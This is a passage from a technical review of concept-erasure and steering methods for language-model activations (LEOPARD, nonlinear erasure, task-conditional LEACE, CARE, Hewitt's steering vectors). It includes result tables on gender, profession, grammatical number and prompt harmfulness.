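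LEOPARD then uses gradient descent to search for an orthogonal projection that minimizes this discrepancy, with the researcher choosing how many dimensions to keep. The edit is still a linear deletion, but the method chooses the residual subspace so that nonlinear probes should fail there too. The search tends to leave part of the gap between the class averages, so the best version first removes that gap with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

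Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT's 768-dimensional encodings of biographies, using neural networks to predict gender and profession. KRaM, an earlier method, edits the encodings with a neural network.

| Edit | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
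| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD brought gender prediction close to chance and preserved more information about profession than KRaM. But it had to delete 618 dimensions, and accuracy on profession fell by 14.5 points. In the earlier tests on these biographies, erasing gender linearly with LEACE lowered it by two points. LEOPARD was worse than KRaM at removing information about dialect from tweets, which Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute to the limits of linear projection when a concept is encoded nonlinearly. When used as an ablation, a deletion this large also risks the same collateral damage as INLP.

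The near-chance scores also depend on the strength of the probes. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) criticises relying on the default neural network in scikit-learn, a software library that Saillenfest and Lemberger also used. Its own tests take the highest accuracy from ten runs with two kinds of nonlinear classifier. Reducing the number of dimensions before training often raised the classifiers' accuracy, so the information must already have been there, and the earlier classifiers had missed it because they were hard to train. A careful researcher can be fairly sure of finding the best linear probe, because fitting one is a convex problem, but has no such assurance when training a neural network.

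### Can nonlinear erasure come with a guarantee?

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each activation x into a code z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between z and c. They prove that under ideal conditions, where the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is fully independent of c, z keeps everything in x except information about the concept.

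The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all other information in the activation. Gender and profession violate this assumption. Simai and colleagues also note that training may not reach the ideal conditions. Their results are still better than those of earlier methods. On BERT encodings of biographies, profession accuracy stayed at about 74%, while gender accuracy was about 56%. On encodings from a Llama model, profession accuracy stayed at about 81%, but gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy.

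The code z can't replace the activation x in a running model, because the later layers were trained on x. A researcher could instead fix one value of c and use it to decode every z. If z is independent of the concept, the decoded activations are too.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. The reasoning is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could then decode it without the key, so nobody could find out what to delete. The guarantee from Simai and colleagues is consistent with the conjecture because it assumes a particular structure for the data.

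The worst case may matter little for explaining a model's behaviour. If the concept is hidden too well for the model's later layers to decode, it can't influence the output through them. The conjecture matters more for privacy, because an attacker can use any probe.

### Hidden overall but readable within groups

Even when no probe can predict a concept after erasure, someone who knows another label can still recover it. Suppose two independent coin flips decide a person's gender and whether they are a nurse. One coordinate of the activation is 1 for female nurses and for men in other jobs, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so no probe can predict gender from this coordinate alone better than chance. But someone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the coordinate, because female nurses have a 1 and male nurses have a 0.

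He and colleagues use this construction, the exclusive-or of two bits, to show that independence from a concept doesn't prevent leakage within groups. If a second coordinate records who is a nurse, a nonlinear probe can combine the two coordinates to recover gender perfectly. But each coordinate has the same average for women and men, so logistic regression learns nothing about gender from them.

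The problem is unavoidable when the concept and the task are associated. The nursing example showed this for linear probes, and He and colleagues prove a version for all probes. If an activation is independent of the concept but still carries information about the task, any score that predicts the task must depend on the concept within at least one task group.

An overall test can miss a concept that is still detectable within groups, as it did for the chest X-rays. After LEACE, the best classifier detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. On the face photographs, LEACE left 91.5–97.3% of the original within-group leakage, measured as how far AUROC exceeded 0.5.

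An alternative, task-conditional LEACE, deletes only the differences within each task group. It applies LEACE to the differences in both groups at once, deleting at most two directions. Fitting it requires both labels for every example, but using it requires neither.

On the data used for fitting, the constraint held, as the algebra predicts. A linear classifier that also received the diagnosis had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. Neither version constrains nonlinear probes. On the faces, the task-conditional version preserved more task information mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

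Another method, which subtracts the overall mean difference from everyone who has the attribute, increased the leakage. The earlier nursing example explains why. There the overall gap was δ = g + 0.15v, with g the gap within each profession and v the gap between nurses and others. Subtracting δ from every woman's activation changes the gap within each profession from g to

g − δ = −0.15v.

After the edit, women differ from men in the same job along the direction that encodes profession. The association is much stronger in the X-rays, where the factor is about 0.77 instead of 0.15. Neural networks detected tubes within diagnosis groups better on the edited encodings than on the unedited ones, with AUROC rising by 0.066 to 0.142.

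### When the data change

A concept can also be hidden from linear probes on one dataset and readable on another. Suppose singular and plural subjects differ by g = (1, 0) in a model's activations, and simple sentences differ from sentences with a relative clause by e = (0, 10). In the fitting data, 95% of the plural examples and 5% of the singular ones have a relative clause. The mean difference between plural and singular is then g + 0.9e = (1, 9), and deleting that direction makes the two averages equal. On new data where sentence structure is unrelated to number, the mean difference is g, and deleting the same direction leaves 99% of its length.

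Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested how directions from such data perform when the association changes. They call each context, such as simple sentences or sentences with relative clauses, an environment. Their method, CARE, learns one direction w₀ that all environments share and a perpendicular direction w_z for each environment z. Its score for an activation h is

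w₀·h + w_z·h + b.

Training fits all the directions together, so the shared direction doesn't have to capture what is specific to one environment. If the environment is unknown, the researcher can use the shared direction alone.

They trained on data in which the environment matched the label 95% of the time, then tested on data where the two were unrelated and on data where the association was reversed. The second concept in the table is whether a prompt is harmful, and its environments are direct requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks.

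| Model, concept and direction | Same association | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, number: mean difference | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2, number: logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-2, number: CARE, shared | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-2B, harm: mean difference | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-2B, harm: logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2B, harm: CARE, shared | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

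In GPT-2, the mean-difference direction mostly captured sentence structure, so deleting it as "the number direction" would mostly have removed that instead of number. The harm direction from CARE also reached 79.7% accuracy on a separate collection of prompts, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, though, CARE's shared direction scored only 44.5% under the reversed association. CARE also needs environment labels, so it can't correct for an association that nobody has thought of.

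Karlekar and colleagues suggest a useful check on whether one direction is enough. They score each example with the direction for the wrong environment and measure how much accuracy falls. In tests with a signal they had built, the fall was near zero when the environments shared a single concept direction and large when each had its own. They did not test erasure, but an auditor could use the same check before deleting a shared direction on the assumption that it covers every context.

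In these experiments too, a direction could classify a concept poorly and still change the model's behaviour. Under the reversed association, GPT-2's mean-difference direction classified only 6% of examples correctly, yet intervening along it shifted the model's choice of verb more than intervening along any other direction in the comparison.

### One direction, several behaviours

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a more direct reason not to equate a direction with a concept. Hewitt studied steering, which is adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that, at different strengths, steers a model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum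 steered it towards a third, unrelated one.

These results contradict the common assumptions that a larger component along a direction means more of the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. One objection is that Hewitt optimised the vectors for this purpose, so they may not resemble anything the model normally uses. Hewitt replies that mean differences are no more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes these vectors. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

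The objection has some force for audits. The experiments show how a model responds to added vectors, but they don't show that it stores four concepts along one direction. If a model did, a linear probe could easily miss them. Suppose a concept is present when the component along u is 2, and absent when it is 1 or 3, with 1 and 3 equally likely. Both classes average 2, so logistic regression learns nothing from the component, although a rule that checks for values near 2 is always right. Deleting u would remove this concept and any others that depend on the same component, so a change in the model's behaviour would not show which concept was responsible.
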